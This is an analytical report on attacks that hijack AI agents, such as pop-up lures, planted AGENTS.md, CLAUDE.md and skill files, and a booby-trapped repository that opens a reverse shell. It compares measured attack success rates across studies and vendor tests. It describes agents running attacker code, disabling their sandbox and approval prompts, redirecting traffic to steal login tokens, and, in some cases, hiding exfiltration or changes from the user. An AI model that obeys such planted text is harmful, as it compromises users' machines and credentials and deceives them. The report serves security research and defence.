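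The user's request matters as much as the page. *Exploiting Computer Control Agents (CCAs)* reports on more than 100 attack scenarios against Claude Computer Use. (Its page is dated February 2024, presumably a mistake for 2025, since the product did not exist until eight months after that date.) In one scenario, the user asked the agent to fix a computer problem with the help of a documentation site. A pop-up advertisement on the site contained an instruction to download and run a script from an unrelated domain. The agent did so, which gave the attacker a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it. In another, the user wanted help setting up a security lab from advice in a forum thread. A comment there linked to a page with a similar command, which the agent also ran.

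Instructions to run a command were less likely to succeed when the user had only asked for a summary, and more likely to succeed during technical jobs such as debugging, because running commands is a normal part of that work. Simple lures that fitted the job often worked better than elaborate attempts to break the model's rules. The report notes a possible objection to its results. If a user tells an agent to follow a website's directions, it is debatable whether following a malicious one counts as a hijacking or as poor use of the tool. This objection has some force in the forum case but less in the pop-up case, because the user had chosen the documentation site and the script came from somewhere else.

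### How agents complete the missing steps

ClickFix pages aimed at people spell out every keystroke because a victim who gets stuck may abandon the attack. Someone who can't find the downloaded file, for example, may give up or call the help desk, and either would end the attack. In ZombAIs, when Claude couldn't find the file, it searched for it. The attacker did not need to know which folder the file was in, the operating system's permission rules or the command for changing the file's permissions.

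Users want this persistence. Someone who asks for a printer driver expects the agent to download the installer, find it, and deal with whatever stops it from starting. Running a malicious program takes the same steps, so a developer can't remove the ability without making the agent fail at ordinary tasks like this one.

Early agents' lack of skill gave them some protection. Many of the attacks in *Exploiting Computer Control Agents (CCAs)* failed because the agent could not scroll properly, find an item or handle a pop-up. A more skilful agent would have carried out more of the attacker's steps. Better judgement could offset this risk, as it did for Claude 4.5 Opus, but an agent does not automatically gain better judgement as it becomes more skilled at operating a computer.

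### Rehearsing an attack

An attacker who targets an agent can often obtain the same product the victim uses and test lures on it in private. Rehberger did this by hand, adjusting the AI ClickFix page until the agent almost never refused. Criminals who target people have to publish a lure to find out whether it works. Each attempt risks a report from someone who recognises it, and a lure that fools one visitor may not fool the next.

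Guardio expects attackers to use one AI system to write scams and test them on the victim's model until one succeeds. A lure that works could then be used against everyone who uses that model. Guardio partly demonstrated this in March 2026. It used Comet's tendency to reason about its own actions to weaken the browser's defences, and got it to fall for a phishing scam in under four minutes, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*. An attacker could presumably test lures for malicious downloads in the same way.

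An attack that works in rehearsal can still fail when used. Given the same page and request on the fake Walmart site, Comet sometimes refused, sometimes asked the user to finish the purchase, and sometimes paid. Attackers can estimate their odds by rehearsing, but those odds can change when the developer updates the model or adds a filter.

Developers can also test attacks in advance. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI uses automated attacks against its own agents to find weaknesses before outsiders do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Anthropic plants prompt injections in simulated web pages when it trains Claude. A fix can protect every user at once, but an attacker needs only one lure that still works, and that lure can endanger every user. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

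### Fixes and tests in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of ZombAIs or AI ClickFix on a model released in 2026, but newer attacks of the same kind exist, and some of them succeed in running code.

MITRE (2026) describes an attack that the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Text on a web page imitated the special markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model then ran a malicious script with a tool that executes commands without restriction. The script added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so the agent would keep following commands from a remote server. In ZombAIs, the attacker had to supply a separate program to receive such commands.

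The largest set of results comes from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. In March 2026 it disclosed a family of attacks called PleaseFix, which Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) presents as the next stage of ClickFix. In one attack, a user asks Perplexity's Comet to accept a calendar invitation, and hidden instructions in the invitation lead the agent to read files on the computer and send them to the attacker, while the user still gets the expected reply. Before the disclosure, Perplexity fixed this by blocking the agent's access to local files. Zenity then got past the block twice by writing the file addresses differently, according to its *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*.

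Those attacks stole data, but at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity showed how an agent confined to a browser can also run code on the user's machine. Many developers run tools on their own computers that they control through a web page, and some of these tools execute any code entered on the page. An agent that opens such a page can use the tool as the developer would. Zenity says it obtained a reverse shell this way by having Comet use software for running AI models locally, and by having Google's Gemini in Chrome use a Jupyter notebook, which is a web page for writing and running code. Chrome had a restriction meant to keep the agent off local pages, but Zenity reports that its researchers quickly got around it.

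The accounts of Chrome seem to conflict. SC Media's conference report, *Agentic anarchy*, says that Chrome with Gemini was the only browser that did well and that the researchers couldn't get it to interfere with local files. But a reverse shell would normally give access to at least some files. SC Media may have meant only direct access through the browser, and Zenity has a commercial interest in the more alarming account.

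Google patched everything that Zenity reported and paid a $1,000 reward. The other companies said they could not reproduce a flaw, did not consider it worth fixing or had seen it before. SC Media notes, however, that Perplexity has since fixed the flaw that let a calendar invitation take over a whole PC. Zenity reported its attacks on Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas browser in late 2025 and early 2026. Both attacks led to account takeovers or fraud and did not involve malware. The flaws were still unpatched in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, and OpenAI was already retiring Atlas by then.

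Another case in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* comes closest to retesting the original attack. The user asks the agent to download a script from an email and run it to change the terminal's appearance, but the script steals the user's access keys. Claude 4.5 Opus avoided the harm in all three runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Because the user asked for the script to be run, the case tests whether an agent checks a program before running it, not whether it ignores instructions from a stranger's web page. An agent as cautious as Opus might well have inspected Rehberger's "support tool", though a compiled program is much harder to read than a script.

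## Instruction files that make agents install malware

Developers train agents to distrust orders on a stranger's web page, but they also build them to follow instruction files. These are text files where a software team explains how an agent should work on its project. An attacker who gets such a file onto a victim's machine no longer has to trick the agent into obeying a web page.

AGENTS.md, the best-known kind of instruction file, contains guidance such as which tools to use and how to run tests. Claude Code reads a similar file called CLAUDE.md. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), cites OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, which reads AGENTS.md before it does any work. If Codex can't find the top folder of a project, it looks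 for the file in the folder where the user started it. An agent started in the wrong folder may therefore take its instructions from whatever AGENTS.md is there.

### The AGENTS.md file in Downloads

On 22 October 2026 Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, reported finding this attack on a customer's computer. *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a coding agent that tried to install function-color, a malicious package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. The company blocked the install before any of the package's code ran. The researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file looked like a set of engineering guidelines, with the harmful section near the end.

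Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security suspects a web page, because Downloads is the one folder where a website can save a file without a click. Its researchers built a page that saves a file this way as the visitor leaves. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page and received an AGENTS.md with harmless text, according to David. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without asking, though they show a download notification. Brave asked for approval.

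Malware already on a machine can also plant instructions. The security company Tenable found that Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm and other package registries, rewrites coding assistants' instruction files. Nothing links the worm to the customer's file.

Operating systems warn about downloaded programs but not plain text files, so an instruction file can sit in Downloads until someone starts an agent there. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in Downloads, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 launches of Claude Code from that folder. The customers are companies, and a company may count because of a single employee, so half of all users don't necessarily do this.

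The agent itself can also download the instruction file. About a quarter of the agent sessions the company monitors open a browser, and an agent that visits a malicious page could save a file containing instructions that an agent follows in a later session.

### Forever Security's tests on Codex and Claude Code

The researchers ran the customer's file unchanged on Codex, inside an isolated virtual machine. Codex obeys an AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, which include Downloads once the user has worked there, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. Whatever the user then asked for, Codex first added a "project tools" program to its own settings, as the file instructed. The command in that entry installed the malicious package through a macOS service for running jobs, which kept the installation outside Codex's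 control. The file also instructed Codex to open a second session without approval prompts or the sandbox that limits what programs can reach.

Codex's settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session runs the attacker's command, whichever project the user opens. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not undo the change to those settings.

Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless program that opens a calculator instead of the malicious package, which the researchers ran only once. The rate therefore measures how reliably Codex followed the file. It is unclear how much damage the malicious package would have done on the customer's computer because, as David notes, the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows, whereas the planted command relied on a Mac tool.

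Weizman and Samet say the file works because it is long and dull. It is 13 kilobytes, and they say Codex refuses a short request to install the package. In the long file, the installation apparently looks like another step in setting up the project.

Claude Code was much harder to fool, and the attack that worked on it was different, so its results are not directly comparable with the 90% figure. The researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, which asked the agent to save a small settings change, supposedly to use a company's internal gateway. The change instead sent Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server rather than Anthropic's, and each request included the token that keeps the user signed in. Claude Code made the change in about 50% of tests. With a captured token, the researchers took over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

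To run code, the researchers could wait for the user to restart Claude Code in the same folder. Their server could then impersonate the model and tell Claude Code to run commands with the sandbox off. To avoid the wait, the file also tried to get Claude Code to start a helper agent, which connects through the researchers' server immediately. Help Net Security reports that this let the researchers run code in the same session in about a fifth of tests. That is the relevant rate for a download-then-execute attack within one session, since the 50% figure is for account theft.

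Settings files that redirect Claude Code also exist outside research experiments. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes two unrelated examples that sent the agent's traffic to third-party services. People had submitted both to VirusTotal, Google's service for scanning suspicious files. Some users may have installed such a file willingly, perhaps for cheaper access, but it still exposes their prompts, code and credentials to whoever runs the server.

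BleepingComputer checked only the download step, and nobody outside Forever Security appears to have repeated the tests on either agent. Forever Security sells a product meant to catch this kind of attack, so the success rates it reports need independent confirmation.

### A setup error as the lure

A demonstration from June 2026 comes closer to ClickFix because the lure is an error message with a remedy attached. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, published it for 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems. They created a repository, a shared folder holding a software project, with ordinary-looking setup notes. A developer copies the repository and asks Claude Code to get the project running. The attack then proceeds as follows:

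1. Claude Code reads the setup notes and installs the packages that the project needs.
2. It tries to use the program, which stops with an error saying that it needs initialising and gives the command to do so.
3. Claude Code runs that command to fix the error.
4. The command starts a setup script. The script looks up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and runs whatever text comes back.
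5. That text opens a reverse shell with the developer's own rights.

The developer sees two lines of output, one announcing the setup and one reporting that the environment is ready.

As in CrashFix, the fault is real. The program won't work until someone runs the command, which is also true of plenty of legitimate software. A person would probably follow the error message too. Claude Code already had a terminal, and fixing errors was part of its task.

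The payload is stored outside the repository, in a text record, so the attacker can change it without altering the project. But the setup script contains the line that fetches the text and runs it. Even without knowing what the text would be, a reviewer would have good reason to ask why a setup script runs unseen instructions from the internet. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they conclude that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack.

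Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate and don't name the model Claude Code was using. The risk they describe also exists without an agent, since running a stranger's project means running code that a stranger wrote. An agent increases the risk by going straight from the error to the fix, without a pause in which the developer might read the script.

In a July 2026 demonstration, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, added files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. A note in the README, the project's introductory document, recommended running a security-checking script, but the script launched a disguised malicious program. The researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to test the project's security. Both agents found the note, decided the script would help, and ran it without asking the user.

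The attack works only if the user has turned on a mode in which a classifier approves commands that appear safe. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that the same files also fooled GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. These newer models sometimes noticed a mismatch between the program and its supposed source code, but ran it anyway. Claude Code had previously stopped a cruder attack, in which a library's maintainer planted an instruction to delete code.

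### Malicious skill files

Developers often get skills from public registries or copy them between projects, which gives attackers another way to reach agents. During early 2026, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra saw a steady rise in VirusTotal submissions of skill files containing risky or malicious instructions. One file instructed the agent to send out passwords and keys as "maintenance" and not to mention this to the user. It had been active for nearly two months without being detected.

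A survey of 98,380 skills from public registries confirmed only 157 as malicious, or about one in 630, according to *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026), which cites it. Yang, Fu and colleagues study what happens once an agent has loaded a malicious skill.

The researchers, based at two Australian universities and the toll-road company Transurban, took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack techniques for testing defences. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 malicious skills. Each skill appeared alongside legitimate ones and presented its command as a "preflight" check that the agent had to run before other work. The researchers then asked an agent to build a simple web app in a folder containing the instruction file.

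The tests covered two command-line agents for developers, Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both could act without human approval and had 120 seconds per run. Across 5,629 completed runs, the attack succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of Gemini CLI runs and 71.6–74.0% of Qwen Code runs. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote of three small language models that read the transcripts. The higher figure adds runs that the vote missed, in which the agent plainly said it would run the command.

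These rates count a run as a success if the agent said it would run the command, even without evidence that it did. A separate check confirmed execution in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their setup, saying that the time limit and a restrictive sandbox usually cut agents off before the command finished. But they also justify the 120-second limit by saying that, in preliminary runs, it gave both agents enough time to invoke or decline the command. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the study can't show how often a real machine would have been infected.

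Qwen Code's stated intent was also hard to judge, because it often mentioned the preflight check and then moved on to the web app without committing to either course. The three judging models counted 94.8%, 72.3% and 22.4% of its runs as successful attacks. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand without seeing the models' votes, and those labels implied a rate of 70.9%. This supports the majority vote, but it rests on one person's reading.

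The researchers consider their rates a lower bound because a real attacker could use more elaborate deception. However, the user's request told the agent to review the files for available skills and carry out the necessary steps without interaction, which makes the agent more likely to obey a "mandatory" step. An ordinary request for a web app might produce less compliance.

Many of the 471 commands only inspect or change the local machine, so the overall rates don't apply directly to downloads. The closest categories involve contacting an outside server. Qwen Code's rate fell to 49.1% for command-and-control and 38.5% for sending data out, while Gemini CLI's stayed above 95% for both. Qwen Code would probably comply with a command that fetches a payload less often than its overall rate suggests.

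Few of the failed attacks were stopped because the agent recognised the danger. Agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in 1.99% of all runs. More often, the agent never mentioned the preflight check, or mentioned it and moved on to building the web app. In 74 runs, Qwen Code skipped the command because it was unrelated to building a web app. Keeping to the user's task can therefore protect an agent that has not noticed an attack, though the AI Now demonstration got around this by making the malicious script look like part of the task.

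### A flaw to patch or intended behaviour

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. In their view, an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an earlier attack, in which a malicious code library wrote its own AGENTS.md when it detected Codex. The file instructed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the delay out of its summary of the work. OpenAI similarly concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses. NVIDIA concedes that the attacker must already be running code and that agents trust AGENTS.md by design.

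OpenAI's argument is strong in that case, because a malicious library can do a lot of damage without Codex. It doesn't apply to a file in the Downloads folder, where the attacker may have no code running on the machine until the agent follows the file's instructions.

Some researchers do see a flaw. Backslash Security, which also attacked Codex through an AGENTS.md file, says a patch now stops its particular payload, but Codex's safety checks still depend on the mode it runs in. Backslash wants organisations to treat instruction files like untrusted programs.

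Developers have repeatedly fixed a related problem in settings files. The security company Check Point found that a project's settings could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project. Another flaw let an attacker route the developer's session through their own server, exposing login details. Both are now fixed, according to ETN's Finnish news article *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*. The second flaw resembles the redirect in Forever Security's test, but in that test the agent read ordinary prose and changed the setting itself.

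Software can block settings from taking effect until the user agrees, but a rule for which sentences of project guidance an agent should follow is much harder to write. The AI Now Institute points out that its README attack avoids the protections around settings files. It argues that no model update can fix the problem while models cannot reliably separate the text they examine from the instructions they should follow. The attack's success on four models shows that newer models had not solved the problem, but it does not show that future models cannot.

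"Nothing to patch" is an overstatement, because makers can limit the harm from features that work as designed. Browser makers, for example, block known phishing sites even though browsers are designed to display web pages. Regardless of any instructions in a file, OpenAI could stop Codex from ever treating Downloads as a trusted folder, or require a person's approval before Codex changes its own settings. Claude Code normally asks for approval before a change like the one in Forever Security's test, which may partly explain why the researchers found it harder to fool.

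Developers of coding tools also rely on users to decide which folders to trust. In July 2026 the company reported a different flaw to Anthropic and Microsoft that let a web page stored in a project read files anywhere on the disk. Both declined the reports and pointed to the prompt that asks whether a developer trusts a folder, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). But Anthropic accepted a report from another company, Noma Security, filed a day after the one it had declined. Weizman says everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise, so the prompt offers "zero protection".

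A trust prompt works particularly badly for the Downloads folder. A developer can look through a project folder's files before approving it, and those files will mostly stay the same. But any website a user visits after approving Downloads may add a file to it.

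## How often agents comply in tests

The skill-file tests counted an attack as successful if the agent said it would run the command, even without evidence that it did. Tests with hostile web pages and pop-ups may count a click on the lure, an attempt at the attacker's task, or a program that ran. All of these measures are called "attack success rate", but the same agent can score 100% on one and zero on another.

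### From the model's words to a changed machine

In *AgentHijack*, published in September 2026, Liu, Sun and colleagues measured the same attack at three points. To make the lure, they used software to slightly adjust the colours of an ordinary 700 by 500 pixel image until a particular model, on seeing a screenshot that contained it, produced the attacker's command. This requires access to the model's internals, so they worked with five small open models. They then put the image on web pages they controlled and gave an agent a harmless task that took it to one of those pages.

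For each run, they recorded whether:

1. the model's output contained the whole target string, meaning the attacker's command;
2. the program that turns the model's output into clicks and keystrokes recognised a valid action of the kind the attacker wanted;
3. the attack had a real effect, such as copying a private key to another folder or stopping a service.

The researchers ran each model once on every combination of 15 attacker goals, two web pages and four user tasks. Of the 600 cases, 507 (84.5%) produced the target string, 282 (47.0%) produced a valid action and 122 (20.3%) had a real effect.

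| Model | Target string | Valid action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS looks like the most vulnerable model in the first column and the safest in the last. It looks safe in the last column because it clicked in the wrong places and drifted off the task, not because it was cautious. The same errors would make it fail at ordinary work.

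The drop from the first column to the second probably overstates how many commands the agents' software rejected. Liu and colleagues describe the target-string measure as an offline test, but in the live runs the browser could crop or compress the image before the model saw it. The attack also depended on the image's position. In a separate check, the image worked in 11 of 12 trials at the position used in training and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions.

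The attacker's goals were to copy, change or delete files, or to stop services, not to download a program. All four user tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, which made the attack easier. The 20.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a fake repair page would infect an agent. The gap of 64 percentage points between the first and last measures is more informative, because it shows how much the success rate depends on which stage of the attack counts as success.

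### Clicks on a lure

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) counts whether agents click on a pop-up, but not what they do afterwards. The study tested agents built on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its rates are out of date, though its way of measuring them is still relevant.

The agents worked on 50 easy desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena. The researchers drew a pop-up on the screen whenever there was room. Each pop-up had a headline summarising the user's request, for example to change a username, followed by an instruction to click at certain coordinates and an "OK" button.

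Agents clicked the pop-up in an average of 92.7% of the steps where it appeared during desktop tasks, and 73.1% during web tasks. The researchers discarded these clicks, so no page opened and no file downloaded. Because the rates count steps rather than tasks, an agent that clicked the pop-up could see it again on the next step, click again and be counted twice.

The wording of the pop-up made a large difference. GPT-4 Turbo, working from plain screenshots, clicked 93.3% of the time when the headline repeated the user's request, and 53.9% when the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen. A fake virus alert, which requires no knowledge of the user, got clicks 90.0% of the time. When the pop-up said "click here" instead of giving coordinates, the rate fell to 11.3%, because the agent had trouble finding the right spot. Agents that also received a numbered list of the items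 on the screen clicked 72.8% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tried warning GPT-4 Turbo in its system prompt. Telling it to ignore pop-ups had no useful effect, and the click rate was 95.9%. A more specific warning, which also told it to ignore on-screen instructions to click, reduced the rate to 52.0%. Putting the warning into the instructions for every step reduced it to 5.9%.

Even then, the agent clicked at least once in 32% of tasks, because it had many chances to click during each task. Removing the words "Please click" from the pop-up raised that share to 44%. The share of tasks is the more useful figure if a single click can start a download.

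Some newer models still click on attackers' pop-ups. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, the April 2026 study with the fake authorisation request, included 50 pop-up tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the option to trust the pop-up in any attempt. The attack succeeded in 94% of tasks against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 44% against Claude 4.5 Opus, and 92–100% against six open models.

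### Attempted and completed attacks

For VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues built copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. In each of 306 test cases, the user asked for something harmless, such as the cheapest pair of glasses, and the attacker's instruction appeared in a pop-up, a chat message or an email. The attacker's tasks included uploading a private file, filling in a form with bank details and running commands. The researchers recorded whether the agent attempted the attacker's task and whether it completed it, rather than only whether it clicked.

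Two of the eight agents, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could use the whole computer and faced 219 of the cases. The other six could use only a browser and faced the remaining 87. These six included agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran every case three times and had three language models judge the logs by majority vote. In a sample of 100 logs, the vote agreed with human labels on 98% of attempts and 95% of completions.

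With access to the whole computer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted from 19% of attacks on the BBC page to 59% on Booking.com. It completed 17% to 46%, depending on the site. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed none on the BBC page and 51% on Messenger. The Messenger figure is the highest completion rate for either computer-use agent, but it comes from only 13 cases. The browser agents attempted at least 94% of the attacks on the three sites with pop-ups and completed 49% to 100%, depending on the model and site.

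Anthropic's computer-use agents were trained to resist prompt injection and had an extra layer of defence, which the browser agents lacked. Cao and colleagues take the gap between the two groups as a sign that these defences help. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed fewer attacks on the full computer than in the browser on Amazon (32% against 100%) and more on Messenger (46% against 17%). The two groups also faced different malicious tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the defences.

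The researchers also tried a prompt-based defence, telling four of the agents to ignore any on-screen instruction that did not match the user's intent. Success rates fell for some combinations of agent and site and rose for others, with no clear overall benefit.

Changing the harmless request had a much larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97% of the attacks when the user asked for help replying to emails, but only 17% when the user asked for a summary of the emails. A test designer can therefore get a high or low rate from the same model by choosing a different harmless request.

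In VPI-Bench, 27 of the computer-use cases are download-then-execute attacks, where the page contains instructions for the agent to fetch a script and run it. But the published rates are per website and combine these cases with file uploads and form filling, so they don't show how often the agents ran the script.

Here too, an agent may attempt an attack but lack the skill to complete it, as happened in AgentHijack. In an extra experiment, UI-TARS attempted 79% of the Amazon attacks and completed none.

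### The fake VPN client

The most direct test of a download-then-execute attack came in February 2025, in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* by Li, Zhou and colleagues. They made a program and presented it as a VPN client, software that sends a computer's internet traffic through another network. They hosted it on a website they deliberately made look suspicious, to see whether an agent would notice.

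The attack went through Reddit, which an agent may consult when its user asks it to get a VPN. It had four steps:

1. The agent came to a post that the researchers had written.
2. The post told it to go to their website to fulfil the user's request.
3. The website told it to download the VPN client and connect, and offered a download button.
4. The agent downloaded the file and ran it.

Anthropic's Computer Use, running on Linux in a container, downloaded and ran a program from an untrustworthy site in 10 of 10 trials once it had reached the post.

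The researchers had planned the same count for MultiOn, a commercial browser agent, but the product went offline before they could do it. In earlier tests, MultiOn had reliably downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF.

Ten trials are enough to show that the attack was no fluke, but too few to determine its exact success rate. If the true rate were 74%, an attacker would still succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes independent trials, and repeated trials of one agent with similar lures are weak evidence of how it would handle a different page.

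The result also depends on the agent having reached the post:

P(program runs) = P(agent reaches the post) × P(program runs | agent reaches the post)

Li and colleagues estimated only the last term. They kept their posts away from busy parts of Reddit to avoid exposing real users, so they did not measure how often an agent would find one during normal work. An attacker could make such encounters more likely by publishing many posts on popular forums.

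The agent may also have trusted the site because it got there through Reddit. In a related test, the researchers tried to get the agent to enter a credit card number on a malicious site. It did so in all 10 trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post, but in none of 10 when they gave it the address directly. They conclude that agents implicitly trust established platforms. They did not report the same comparison for the VPN client, so it is unclear whether the suspicious site would have worked alone, as Rehberger's "support tool" page did.

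This test also took place only a few months after Anthropic released Computer Use, so the 10 out of 10 result shows how that early product behaved and is not an estimate for current Claude models.

### Malware in the course of ordinary requests

The malware tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* provide newer evidence about agents running harmful programs. The paper has 300 handwritten tasks, each with a harmless request from the user. The danger comes from something the agent finds along the way or from the result of doing what the user asked. The paper counts only concrete harm, so an agent that visits a phishing page but enters nothing there is rated safe.

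The researchers tested eight models individually, as well as systems that combine several models. As with the pop-ups, an attack counted as successful if the agent caused harm in at least one of three runs. GPT-4o judged the runs against written descriptions of the harm, except in the pop-up tasks, where the position of the click determined the result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the 300 tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%. Most of the other agents caused harm in more than 90%.

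Of the 32 tasks in the malware category, Sonnet failed in 16 (50.0%) and Opus in nine (28.1%). The six open models failed in 84–100%. A related category covers code injection, where a software project contains a harmful setup script. Of these 13 tasks, Sonnet failed in ten and Opus in nine. The researchers found from the logs that both models had relied on the project's README and run setup scripts without reading them. Opus would often open a lone script from an email before running it, but not a script inside a tidy project folder.

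Combining models raised the failure rate. In one system, GPT-5 divided the user's request into smaller steps and Sonnet carried them out on the screen. This system failed in 87.5% of the malware tasks, compared with 50.0% for Sonnet alone. To find out why, the researchers retested Sonnet on 43 tasks that it had refused when working alone but had carried out as part of the system. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original request again, and in 79.1% when given the list of smaller steps. It is hard to tell the purpose of a task from a single step, such as typing a username or opening a file.

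When the Claude models refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered a task once they had started it. This makes download-then-execute attacks a particular problem, because a malicious download may not appear until the agent is well into its work.

The researchers tested a defence on 50 tasks in which Opus had caused harm in all three runs, adding a prompt instruction to check for harmful actions and refuse them. Opus's rate of causing harm fell from 100% to 50%, and Sonnet's fell from 98% to 84%. Of two small open models, UI-TARS fell from 96% to 90% and EvoCUA-8B stayed at 100%. Some of Opus's improvement could be chance, because the researchers chose the tasks based on its earlier runs. A model that usually causes harm on a task may do so three times in a row and then avoid it on the next run, even without the instruction.

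### What developers report for newer models

AI companies publish much lower rates for their latest models. Many of these rates appear in system cards, the testing reports that accompany a model's release.

In browser-use tests, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without extra safeguards, and 1.4% succeeded with the company's improved safeguards.

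Operating a graphical interface was riskier for the next version, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

If each attempt on the graphical interface had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached a 79% success rate after only eight attempts. The successes were probably concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak, while in others it resisted for much longer. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

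Anthropic's later models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a single-attempt attack success rate of about 0.4% for computer use, compared with 17.8–20.0% for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could still be around 2%. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

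OpenAI's figures cover more than computer use, because indirect injections can arrive through web pages, emails, files or tool output. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an August 2026 update in which 3.77% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

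OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. That is a different test from planting instructions in a web page. According to a third-party account by Tenten, unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. With a feature called Auto-Review, the rates were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. These are not injection rates either, because an agent can do something unintended without an attacker.

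None of these figures measures download-then-execute attacks separately, and the Claude figures don't include the newer Opus 5.5. Even if the overall rate is low, the rate could be higher for a lure that closely matches the user's task.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* also tested newer models on 216 of VPI-Bench's computer-use cases. The attacks succeeded 65.3% of the time against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 44.3% of the time against Claude 4.5 Opus. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 30% of the computer-use attacks across the five sites combined. The rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is about twice as high, but the two studies used different counting rules, so the newer model may not be more vulnerable.

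However, Cao and colleagues averaged the results of three runs, whereas the later team appears to have counted a case if any of three runs succeeded. With a 30% chance in each run, the chance of at least one success in three independent runs is:

1 − (1 − 0.30)³ ≈ 66%

Repeated runs of the same case are not fully independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller. But the counting rule alone could still explain much of the difference between the two Claude models.

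The attackers in these studies also had different advantages. The pop-up researchers knew the user's request, and the AgentHijack team had access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues used plain text that anyone could write, but they counted only what happened after the agent reached it. Anthropic's automated attacker could make repeated attempts. The same agent will tend to show a higher compliance rate in a study with a stronger attacker.

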